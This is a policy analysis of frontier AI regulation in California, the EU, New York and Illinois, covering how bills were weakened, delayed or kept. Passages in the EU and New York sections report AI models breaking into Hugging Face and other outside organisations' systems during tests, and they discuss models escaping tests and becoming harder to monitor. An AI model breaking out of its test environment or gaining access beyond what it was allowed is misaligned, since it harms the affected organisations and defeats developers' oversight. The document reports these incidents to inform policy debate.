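Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 fits poorly with some of his stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold and reserved its main duties for companies with large revenues, so it too focuses on the largest developers. It also applies regardless of how people use a model. In September 2025 CalChamber, CCIA and the trade group TechNet objected that SB 53 still overlooked risky models from small companies. If overlooking those models had been the decisive fault in SB 1047, Newsom should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

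However, a crude threshold does less damage in a disclosure law. If the threshold covers a harmless model by mistake, SB 53 makes its developer publish some documents, whereas SB 1047 would have required audits and a shutdown capability. Newsom's call for better evidence also fits his later decision to commission the California Report, much of whose advice SB 53 followed. Most plausibly, he vetoed SB 1047 because he thought its duties were too heavy for the evidence available. That concern is close to a worry about competitiveness, but a governor could hold it without expecting anyone to leave California.

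CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have put California's place as the global hub of innovation at tremendous risk. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that he had "buckled under industry pressure". In the same article, the founder of the campaign group Common Sense Media said of Newsom, a possible 2028 presidential candidate, "He needs money from the tech industry." Companies can withhold donations without leaving the state, so pressure through donations would not be evidence of competition between states.

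### How SB 53 changed during 2025

SB 53 started as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 before it contained the disclosure duties. Wiener added those on 8 July, after the California Report came out. The amended bill left out SB 1047's most demanding provisions, which were a shutdown requirement, a ban on releasing dangerous models, duties for computing providers and new liability for harm, so most of the weakening happened between the two bills.

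The July version still went further than the final law in some ways. It covered every developer that had trained a model above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. From 2027, the attorney general could have changed the definition of a covered developer by regulation. But according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the attorney general could have covered only well-resourced developers at the frontier, and would have had to ask the legislature for authority to cover others.

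On 16 July the committee made the bill stricter by adding yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee approved the bill 9–0 despite industry objections.

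The audit requirement lasted about six weeks. Transformer reported that legislators removed it in late August and raised the revenue threshold at the same time. A floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025) shows that the 2 September version still let the attorney general redefine coverage, but the 5 September version did not. The table lists the main changes after 8 July and draws on these legislative analyses.

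| In the bill by | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Adds yearly outside audits from 2030 | Stronger |
| 17 July | Requires notice to law enforcement within 24 hours of an imminent threat | Stronger |
| 17 July | Requires developers to disclose whether they can shut a model down | Stronger |
| 17 July | Exempts developers with revenue of $100 million or less | Weaker |
| 2 September | Removes the audits | Weaker |
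| 2 September | Raises the revenue threshold to $500 million | Weaker |
| 2 September | Lowers the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 | Stronger |
| 5 September | Replaces the attorney general's power over coverage with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Weaker |
| 5 September | Cuts the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million | Weaker |
| 5 September | Makes risk assessments of internally used models confidential | Weaker |
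| 5 September | Makes a theft of model weights reportable only if it leads to death or injury | Weaker |
| 5 September | Drops the shutdown disclosure | Weaker |
| 5 September | Removes contractors from the whistleblower protections | Weaker |
| 5 September | Requires a short model report from smaller frontier developers | Stronger |
| 5 September | Requires large developers to review their frameworks every year | Stronger |
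| 5 September | Moves incident reports from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services | Neutral |

Lowering the casualty threshold made the bill stricter, but legislators offset part of that change by narrowing the rest of the definition. The July text counted harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the signed law counts only harm from a single incident. The law therefore covers one incident that kills 60 people, which the July text did not, but not a campaign of twelve attacks that kill ten people each, which the July text did cover. The July text also covered models that assist in a cyberattack, whereas the signed law counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight.

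The committee wrote in September that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), quotes Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, as saying that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Neither source records who asked for which change.

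Legislators gave the opponents only some of what they wanted. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet also wanted companies to have 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, and thought the new whistleblower rules were unnecessary. The final law includes the whistleblower rules but not the 60-day correction period.

### Two explanations for the retreat

The threat of companies leaving may have lowered California's standard. Companies and their allies warned of departures in 2024, and SB 53 left out the duties they had complained about most. But neither Newsom's veto message nor the committee's analyses cite the warnings as the reason, so the record shows the weaker rules that a race to the bottom would produce but doesn't establish that the threat caused them.

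The warnings also became less prominent in 2025, while the concessions continued. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still argued that SB 53 could push AI development "out of state or abroad". But Transformer found that the industry now complained mainly about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, and that it mostly did so in Wiener's office rather than in public.

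California's decision to drop the shutdown requirement is weak evidence for this explanation. CSIS found that the newer frontier bills in New York, Illinois and Michigan also left it out, although those states have far fewer AI companies to lose. Objections to the requirement, particularly from people who build on openly released models, are a more likely cause. The decision to drop the audit is better evidence, because Illinois later adopted one and California, which has the most to lose, did not. Even so, developers could not have avoided California's audit by moving their headquarters, and they would have had more than four years to prepare for it.

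Another explanation is that California traded a bill that could not become law for one that could. The votes partly support this. The legislature passed SB 1047, so the obstacle was the governor. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had enough support in the Senate but was five votes short in the Assembly. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that SB 53 passed the Assembly by 59 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. The Senate majority was almost the same for both bills, but Newsom signed the milder one.

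In exchange, California got the first American law on frontier AI safety. Wiener told the committee's September hearing that passing it would send "a very, very loud signal around the country". Other states could have studied the text of a failed bill, but they would have had no working example. If only a weaker law could pass, accepting it did more to spread disclosure rules than a second veto would have.

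This explanation fits the differences between SB 1047 and SB 53 better than it fits the cuts made to SB 53 in August and September 2025. The legislature may have needed to drop the release ban and the shutdown requirement to get any law at all. It is much less clear that Newsom would have vetoed SB 53 over an audit requirement starting in 2030 or a $10 million penalty, so some of the late concessions may have been unnecessary.

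Both explanations could be true, since Newsom might have refused to sign a stricter bill because he feared losing companies. The best evidence of his reasons would be records of the negotiations between his office and Wiener, particularly any that show who wanted the audit removed and why. A memo about lost jobs or tax revenue would support the exit explanation, while one about the shortage of qualified auditors would suggest a practical objection.

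Companies' internal plans would be less useful. They could show whether OpenAI or anyone else seriously considered moving staff out of California in 2024, but a threat to leave can persuade a governor even if the company doesn't intend to carry it out.

California's next decision on audits may provide better evidence of why it dropped the requirement. Large developers will have to pay for Illinois's yearly audit anyway, so a matching requirement in California would give them little new reason to leave. If California feared being the only strict state, it should now be more willing to restore the audit. If its officials objected to audits themselves, the Illinois law gives them less reason to change their minds. The comparison will be imperfect because Newsom's successor, who takes office in January 2027, may have different views.

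## What the European Union softened, delayed and kept

In July 2026, the European Union postponed the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems by 16 months, six days before they were due to apply. Lawmakers did not postpone the Act's duties for frontier developers, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on the date the high-risk rules had been due to apply. Whether Europe gave way to competitiveness arguments therefore depends on which rules are meant. The high-risk rules cover uses such as sorting job applications and bind companies in many industries, including many European ones, while the frontier duties bind a small number of developers, most of them American.

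### The bargain of 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to require developers of every foundation model, whatever its size, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. National governments also had to agree to the law, and CSIS found that their negotiators were reluctant from the start to impose duties on frontier developers.

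That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They worried that binding duties would hold back European developers, particularly Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which had both lobbied against such duties. This is the clearest case of a competitiveness argument against the frontier rules.

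Negotiators reached a deal in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, the four frontier duties now in Article 55. Probably only one or two models exceeded the threshold of 10^25 operations at the time, so smaller European developers escaped the heavier duties. The three governments also got a code to fill in the details, but the duties themselves were binding and carried fines. President Emmanuel Macron complained within days that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

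The governments therefore narrowed the Parliament's proposal without defeating it. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed a year later, included measures that even the Parliament's strictest members had never considered. According to CSIS, European negotiators did not consider mandatory shutdown powers or duties for the owners of computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome.

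### How the Code of Practice changed

The Act's four frontier duties are broadly worded, so much of what they require in practice depends on the Code of Practice. The AI Office appointed independent experts to write the Code, and nearly 1,000 people took part. Some of the experts also advised California. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

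The drafters shortened the list of risks that every signatory must assess. The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination, but the March draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider. Several lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested that a voluntary code should not narrow a law they had agreed. The final Code names four compulsory risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
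- loss of control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must still consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, when they decide what else to assess.

Companies partly lost the argument over outside evaluation. The Act lets a developer evaluate its own model, but the Code requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators. According to CSIS, companies objected that this went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's drafters, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

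The Code kept the duty to get outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if its new model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. The first exception makes sense when a company releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. The second is easier to abuse, because a company that would rather avoid scrutiny has little reason to search hard. To limit this, companies should start looking early and treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when they judge the risks. Even with both exceptions, the Code requires more outside evaluation than California's law.

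The Code requires companies to publish less than California does. The regulator can read the full framework and model reports, but signatories have to publish summaries of them only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several national governments to oppose adoption of the draft Code. The Commission published the final version anyway and kept outside evaluation in it. The letter may have encouraged the drafters to simplify the text, but companies were also asking for that, so the simplification is weak evidence of American influence.

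### Who signed

By the start of August 2025, 26 organisations had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code risked slowing AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, which weakened the Code's authority, but the Act still binds the company. None of the large Chinese developers had signed.

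Mistral's decision to sign the Code is informative because European governments had cited the company's interests in 2023. In early July 2025 its chief executive joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the Act, but the company still signed the Code that summer. It evidently preferred fewer duties but found the Code's duties acceptable.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

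In autumn 2025, the law firm Freshfields contrasted California, where Governor Newsom was signing SB 53, with the EU, which was discussing whether to "stop the clock" on parts of the AI Act. That November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The table lists their main effects, based on the final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

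| Rule | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | Apply from 2 August 2026 | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Delayed by 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2027 | Apply from 2 August 2028 | Delayed by a year |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Apply from 2 August 2026 | Systems already on sale have until 2 December 2026 | Delayed by four months for those systems |
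| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it | Weaker |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Stronger |
| The four frontier duties | Apply since 2 August 2025 | Same | Unchanged |

Some products will remain exempt long after the delay ends. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before they apply, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. Suppose a company starts selling hiring software in October 2027. Under the old dates, the software would have had to comply from its first day. Under the new dates, the company can keep selling the same design to private employers for years without complying. If it sells to public authorities, it has until August 2030 to comply.

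The Omnibus did not change the duties for frontier models. Articles 51 to 56 of the Act cover general-purpose models, and the Omnibus amended only Article 56(6), which concerns codes of practice. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code by a legal act that gives it "general validity" across the EU. It now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The European Parliament and Council explained that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The change removes one way to give the Code more authority over companies that refused to sign it. The law firm Steptoe also concluded, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, that the Omnibus neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose models.

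The Omnibus made supervision of frontier developers stricter in one respect, by expanding the AI Office's exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a company's own model, which would include many chatbots. For these systems, the office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and order a company to give it access. It can also impose daily penalties on a company that resists, of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or €5 million a day for a company with €36.5 billion in yearly turnover. These powers apply to products rather than to the four duties for models, but they affect many of the same companies.

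### Simplification or retreat

The official explanation for the delay is that the technical standards telling companies how to comply with the high-risk rules were late. The national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules were also late. The European Parliament and Council wrote that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that the amendments would not reduce the Act's level of protection.

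Good evidence supports part of this account. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which national contact point would handle supervision, although the deadline was August 2025. A company can't easily prove that it complies when the standard is unfinished and the authority that would check doesn't exist yet.

But missing standards don't explain everything in the Omnibus. Lawmakers weakened the duty on staff knowledge because it burdened companies, particularly small ones. In the text, they also cite competitiveness as a reason for helping companies that must follow several EU laws at once. The exemption for products launched during the delay is also hard to reconcile with the claim that protection stays the same.

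Critics think competitiveness explains much more. A New York Times investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. The newspaper called the law, once hailed as a blueprint, a cautionary tale. More than a hundred campaign groups called the Commission's wider digital package, which also proposed changes to data protection law, a historic rollback of digital rights.

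In a September 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed heavy and inconsistent regulation, including the AI Act, for holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act's high-risk rules and its duties for general-purpose models. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that there would be no pause.

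Two months later, Draghi made a narrower request, to pause the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood. He said that the Act's first rules had taken effect without major complications and that the Code had helped to clarify responsibilities. In November the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk stage, largely as Draghi had asked, but left in place the frontier duties that the business leaders had also wanted delayed.

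This sequence makes it likely that competitiveness arguments affected the outcome, but it can't show that they caused it. The standards were late regardless of what Draghi said. The Commission also had a simple reason to treat the two sets of rules differently. In its explanation of the proposal, copied on the EU parliaments' website IPEX, it notes that the duties for general-purpose models already applied, while most of the high-risk rules did not. Companies had a finished Code for the frontier duties, so the argument about missing standards did not support postponing them.

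The American government's influence is harder to find in the text. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That November, days after the Commission published its proposal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules. But lawmakers kept the frontier duties, which fall mainly on American companies, and relieved manufacturers, banks and employers, which include many of Europe's largest companies. If Washington had determined what Europe cut, the frontier duties would probably have been cut first. Lawmakers seem to have been more concerned about the cost to European business than about the complaints of foreign developers.

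In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people to sue when an AI system harmed them. The Commission said that it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive could have affected frontier developers, but its withdrawal left the four frontier duties intact. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the directive, still complained in 2026 that the Commission had neglected liability.

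### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The critics' strongest remaining argument is that a government can keep a duty in the statute but relieve companies of it by never checking whether they comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million, far more than any of the three states can impose for one violation.

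The EU's rules were tested almost immediately. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post. Anthropic and Google each later reported that their models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the office. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative, but in these requests it assumed that developers had their documents ready. Developers of the most powerful models also received questions about the frontier duties. The Commission confirmed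 on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, some about safety and others about copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

The office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, having decided that the documents they volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission sent further questions in November about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about evidence that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

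These requests go well beyond anything California is known to have done, and the AI Office could make them without waiting for a company to report anything.

The office's legal position is less certain than its questions suggest. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer could argue that the Act does not cover an escape during such a test.

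That argument has at least two answers. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into a real company's systems has left the simulated ones, though its developer never intended a real-world test. Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing a model, not only from selling or using it. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption would not help a developer if the model was already on sale in Europe when the test took place. No court has ruled on these questions, and the Omnibus, which lawmakers finished before the July break-in, did not clarify them.

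Staffing also limits the office. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is little more than one person for each company that received a request. The Omnibus requires the office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process. Voss said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

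The Commission's public statements have been much firmer. In September, Regnier, who had ruled out a pause the year before, said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, however, the office had publicly done no more than ask questions. In an open letter, three policy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those reports.

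Four months is a short time to investigate a large company and prepare a decision that will survive in court, so the lack of fines does not yet show that the office is reluctant to impose them. It would be more worrying if the office received incomplete answers about the break-ins and did nothing.

### What market size does not provide

The companies that asked for a pause stayed in the European market when the Commission refused to suspend the frontier duties, which supports Bradford's claim that a large market is too valuable for companies to leave.

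European governments softened and delayed their rules because they feared that European companies would fall behind competitors in America and China, and the size of their market did not remove that fear. They weakened the 2023 proposal in order to protect developers that had not threatened to leave, and they delayed the high-risk rules while access to hundreds of millions of customers still gave them leverage. A large market may even add to the fear, because a rule that applies to everyone who sells in Europe also applies to the European companies that sell most of their products there.

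The frontier duties were easier to keep because few European companies are subject to them, so their survival is weaker evidence of European resolve than it first appears. If Mistral or another European developer grew large enough to face the AI Office's strictest scrutiny, governments might ask for exceptions, as they did in 2023.

The same fear affects whether Europe will adopt stricter rules. The New York Times reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to go further after the summer's incidents, partly because doing so might hurt Europe if other countries did not follow. The Commission has also been seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. It would need such an agreement less if it expected Europe's market alone to spread its rules.

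## Whether other states matched, exceeded or undercut California

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares California's frontier AI law with those of New York and Illinois, the only other states that had enacted one by October 2026. New York began with a tougher bill than California's but gave up its most demanding provision. Illinois adopted most of the text that the other two laws share and added the yearly audit that California had dropped.

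### What New York's legislature passed in 2025

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, almost a month before Senator Wiener added disclosure duties to SB 53. That July, Carnegie Endowment (2025) named the California, New York and Michigan bills as the three most significant on frontier risk. It found that legislators in several states had begun to rely more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

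The June text of New York's RAISE Act restricted deployment more than California's SB 53 does. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, had contained a similar ban, but SB 53 does not. The New York bill treated a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban would also have covered models that the public never saw.

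The definition of critical harm narrowed the ban. It required death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that did something criminal with little human intervention. When another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

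The June text was also much broader than SB 53 on incidents. A developer had to report any of the following within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- theft, accidental release or escape of model weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
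- unauthorised use of a model.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July 2026 break-in by its models. Under New York's June 2025 text, OpenAI would probably have had to tell the state's attorney general and homeland security division within three days. The company could still have argued that the incident was not evidence of a risk to 100 lives.

New York's bill also defined large developers by spending rather than revenue, as companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore have come under the full set of duties. A smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, also counted as a frontier model once its computing cost passed $5 million.

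On other points, the June text required less than SB 53 does. It did not require a report for each new model or a summary of the risks from internal use, and it did not protect whistleblowers. Its threshold of 100 casualties was twice California's.

### What Governor Hochul's amendments changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report that legislators introduced the agreed amendment in January, and it became law in March.

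New York's amendment removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. It also replaced the state's list of reportable incidents with California's, which mostly covers incidents that cause death or injury. The amendment dropped the spending test and the distillation clause, so a developer that spends $8 million distilling a small model now has no duties for that model unless its training uses more than 10^26 operations. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%.

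Other changes made the law stricter. New York adopted California's threshold of 50 casualties, report for each new model, confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and basic duties for smaller frontier developers. It kept its own 72-hour deadline and some of its requirements for detailed descriptions. The June text required developers to describe their testing procedures in detail, and the final law requires the same for every subject in the framework.

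Botero and Zweifel-Keegan see the amendment as an example of their "Sacramento Effect". But a reader who compares New York's June text with the final law could equally conclude that the governor weakened a strong bill to match California's law. Winshell (2025) had already reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California weakened its own bill after technology companies lobbied. On this reading, California first lowered its own standard, which then led New York to lower its standard too.

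New York imitated California, as their shared revenue threshold shows. Legislators introduced New York's amendment less than four months after Newsom signed SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, helped write the California Report on which SB 53 drew, so he isn't a neutral judge of the law's influence.

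In Vogel's account of the California effect, the stricter government leads the laxer one to raise its standards. New York did move towards California's stricter position on the casualty threshold, model reports and internal use, but it moved towards California's milder position on the release ban, the fines and the definition of an incident. Those last three provisions were the most likely to cost a developer money or delay a product, so "cut down to California's level" describes the main change better than "Sacramento Effect" does.

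It is harder to say whether California's example caused the cuts. Hochul might have refused to sign a release ban even without SB 53, as Newsom did in 2024. If so, SB 53 provided a text she could accept and may have saved New York's law. But if she would otherwise have signed the June text, New York lost its ban because of SB 53. Records of her office's talks with legislators would help to settle this. If they showed that her office asked to remove the ban before September 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill, that would suggest she had reasons of her own.

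Not everyone thinks dropping the ban was a mistake. In his comparison for AEI, Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. The RAISE Act became laxer on these points, but people are worse off only if the ban would have worked.

### How Illinois kept the audit

Illinois legislators had several approaches to choose from in 2026. One bill, SB 3312, would have required developers to report safety incidents and publish their risk-management protocols, according to Free State Foundation (2026). Another, SB 3444, would have limited when people could sue a developer over large-scale harm. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that a developer would have qualified for this protection if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally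 or recklessly.

SB 3444 is the closest any of these states came to undercutting California. It would have protected developers from lawsuits in return for documents that most of them already published. A state that wanted to attract AI companies could have made that its main offer.

The Illinois legislature instead sent Governor JB Pritzker the stricter SB 315. The bill passed with broad support (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026), and Pritzker signed it on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

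Advocates had also pushed for independent audits in California and New York, but neither state's final law included the requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI supported the audit requirement in Illinois.

Illinois legislators had passed SB 315 by early June, before the OpenAI break-in, so the audit requirement was not a reaction to it. They may have found it easier to add a duty because California and New York had already settled most of the text, which left fewer provisions to fight over. Illinois also had fewer AI companies to lose. Both explanations fit the record, but with only one state to examine, it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

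### Scoring the provisions against SB 53

The table scores New York's June 2025 text, New York's final law and Illinois's law against SB 53 as Newsom signed it. "Equal" includes duties that neither law contains. The June 2025 scores rely mainly on Gluck, and the others on the statutes.

| Provision | New York, June 2025 | New York, final | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and models covered | Mixed (spending test, distilled models, no duties for smaller developers) | Equal | Equal |
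| Casualty threshold | Weaker (100) | Equal (50) | Equal (50) |
| Release of dangerous models | Stricter (banned) | Equal (no ban) | Equal (no ban) |
| Safety framework | Mixed (safeguards required, fewer subjects) | Stricter ("in detail") | Equal |
| Report for each new model | Weaker (none) | Equal | Equal |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Weaker (none) | Stricter (regulator must agree to a different schedule) | Stricter (same as New York) |
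| Events that count as incidents | Stricter (no injury needed) | Equal | Equal |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Stricter (72 hours, but no 24-hour rule for imminent danger) | Stricter (72 hours) | Stricter (72 hours) |
| Independent audit | Equal (none) | Equal (none) | Stricter (yearly) |
| Maximum penalty | Stricter ($10 million, then $30 million) | Stricter for repeat violations ($3 million) | Stricter for repeat violations ($3 million) |
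| Whistleblower protection | Weaker (none) | Weaker (none) | Equal |
| Public list of large developers | Equal (none) | Stricter | Stricter |

New York's final law is stricter than SB 53 on five of the twelve provisions, equal on six and weaker on one. Illinois's law is stricter on five and equal on seven. No state has yet passed a frontier AI law weaker overall than California's.

A count like this gives a filing schedule the same weight as a ban on releasing dangerous models. The same method rates New York's June text as even with SB 53, with four stricter provisions and four weaker ones, though it would have burdened developers much more. Most of the final laws' stricter provisions concern deadlines, schedules and wording, and only the audit is likely to cost a developer much.

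California and New York differ on six of the provisions in the table, so Illinois could copy either a stricter or a milder version of each. It chose the stricter version of five: New York's incident deadline, repeat penalty, rule on schedules and public list, and California's whistleblower protection. It chose the milder wording only for the framework. This is nearly the opposite of what the race-to-the-bottom view predicts.

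### The states that passed nothing

Three states are a small and unrepresentative sample. California, New York and Illinois were among the five states with the most AI bills in 2025, according to Consumer Federation of America (2025), and Democrats govern all three. They might well have regulated frontier AI without an example to follow. Texas and Maryland, the other two in the top five, have no frontier laws.

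Other bills have moved more slowly. In late 2025, The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reported that similar legislation was before the legislatures of Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois. Only Illinois had enacted its bill by October 2026. Michigan's HB 4668 was already one of the three leading frontier AI bills in July 2025, but CSIS still treated it as a pending bill in June 2026. Massachusetts's S. 2630 was no further along. The Michigan and Massachusetts legislatures both end their two-year sessions around the new year, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

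A sample of well-known bills also makes success look more common than it is. Three of the six state bills that CSIS compared became law, but analysts tend to study bills that have already attracted attention. CSIS's six do not include New Jersey's S 1802, which would require companies to test their AI systems for safety and report the results to the state. The Consumer Federation of America cites a database in which governors signed 219 of 1,065 AI bills in 2025, or 21%. That figure covers every kind of AI bill, from deepfakes to government purchasing, so it doesn't measure how often frontier bills become law either.

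The similarity of the three laws is limited evidence that states copied one another, because only some kinds of bills become law. CSIS found that the bills most favourable to regulation failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed into law. If ten legislatures each wrote a frontier bill independently, and every governor refused to sign a release ban or a shutdown requirement, the surviving laws would look much alike without any copying. Selection of this kind would not explain why the laws share arbitrary numbers, such as the revenue threshold.

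States that passed no frontier AI law may have had reasons unrelated to competition for companies. Many have few legislators who follow the subject, and some may prefer to wait for Congress. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* attributes the narrowing of AI laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas to federal pressure. The same pressure could have discouraged frontier bills elsewhere.

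De jure spread has been fast but narrow by number of states. California, New York and Illinois make up 6% of states and have about a fifth of the country's population. By comparison, 17 states follow California's car standards and 23 have comprehensive privacy laws. New York and Illinois both enacted frontier laws within ten months of SB 53, whereas states began copying California's car standards in large numbers only about a decade after Congress let them.

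### California's next step

California added to its own rules in September 2026. Newsom signed all four bills that OpenAI endorsed in its 9 September post (Lehane), two of them that same day.

| Bill | Main effect | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets up state-approved organisations that can assess AI systems for safety | 9 September 2026 |
| AB 1405 | Creates a compulsory register of AI auditors | 9 September 2026 |
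| SB 1119 | Protects children who use companion chatbots | 10 September 2026 |
| AB 1864 | Makes gene synthesis companies check their customers and orders | 30 September 2026 |

None of these laws changes what a frontier developer must disclose. AB 1864 comes closest to the risks covered by SB 53, because someone who used AI to design a biological weapon might still need to order genetic material. But it places duties on the companies that make the material (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

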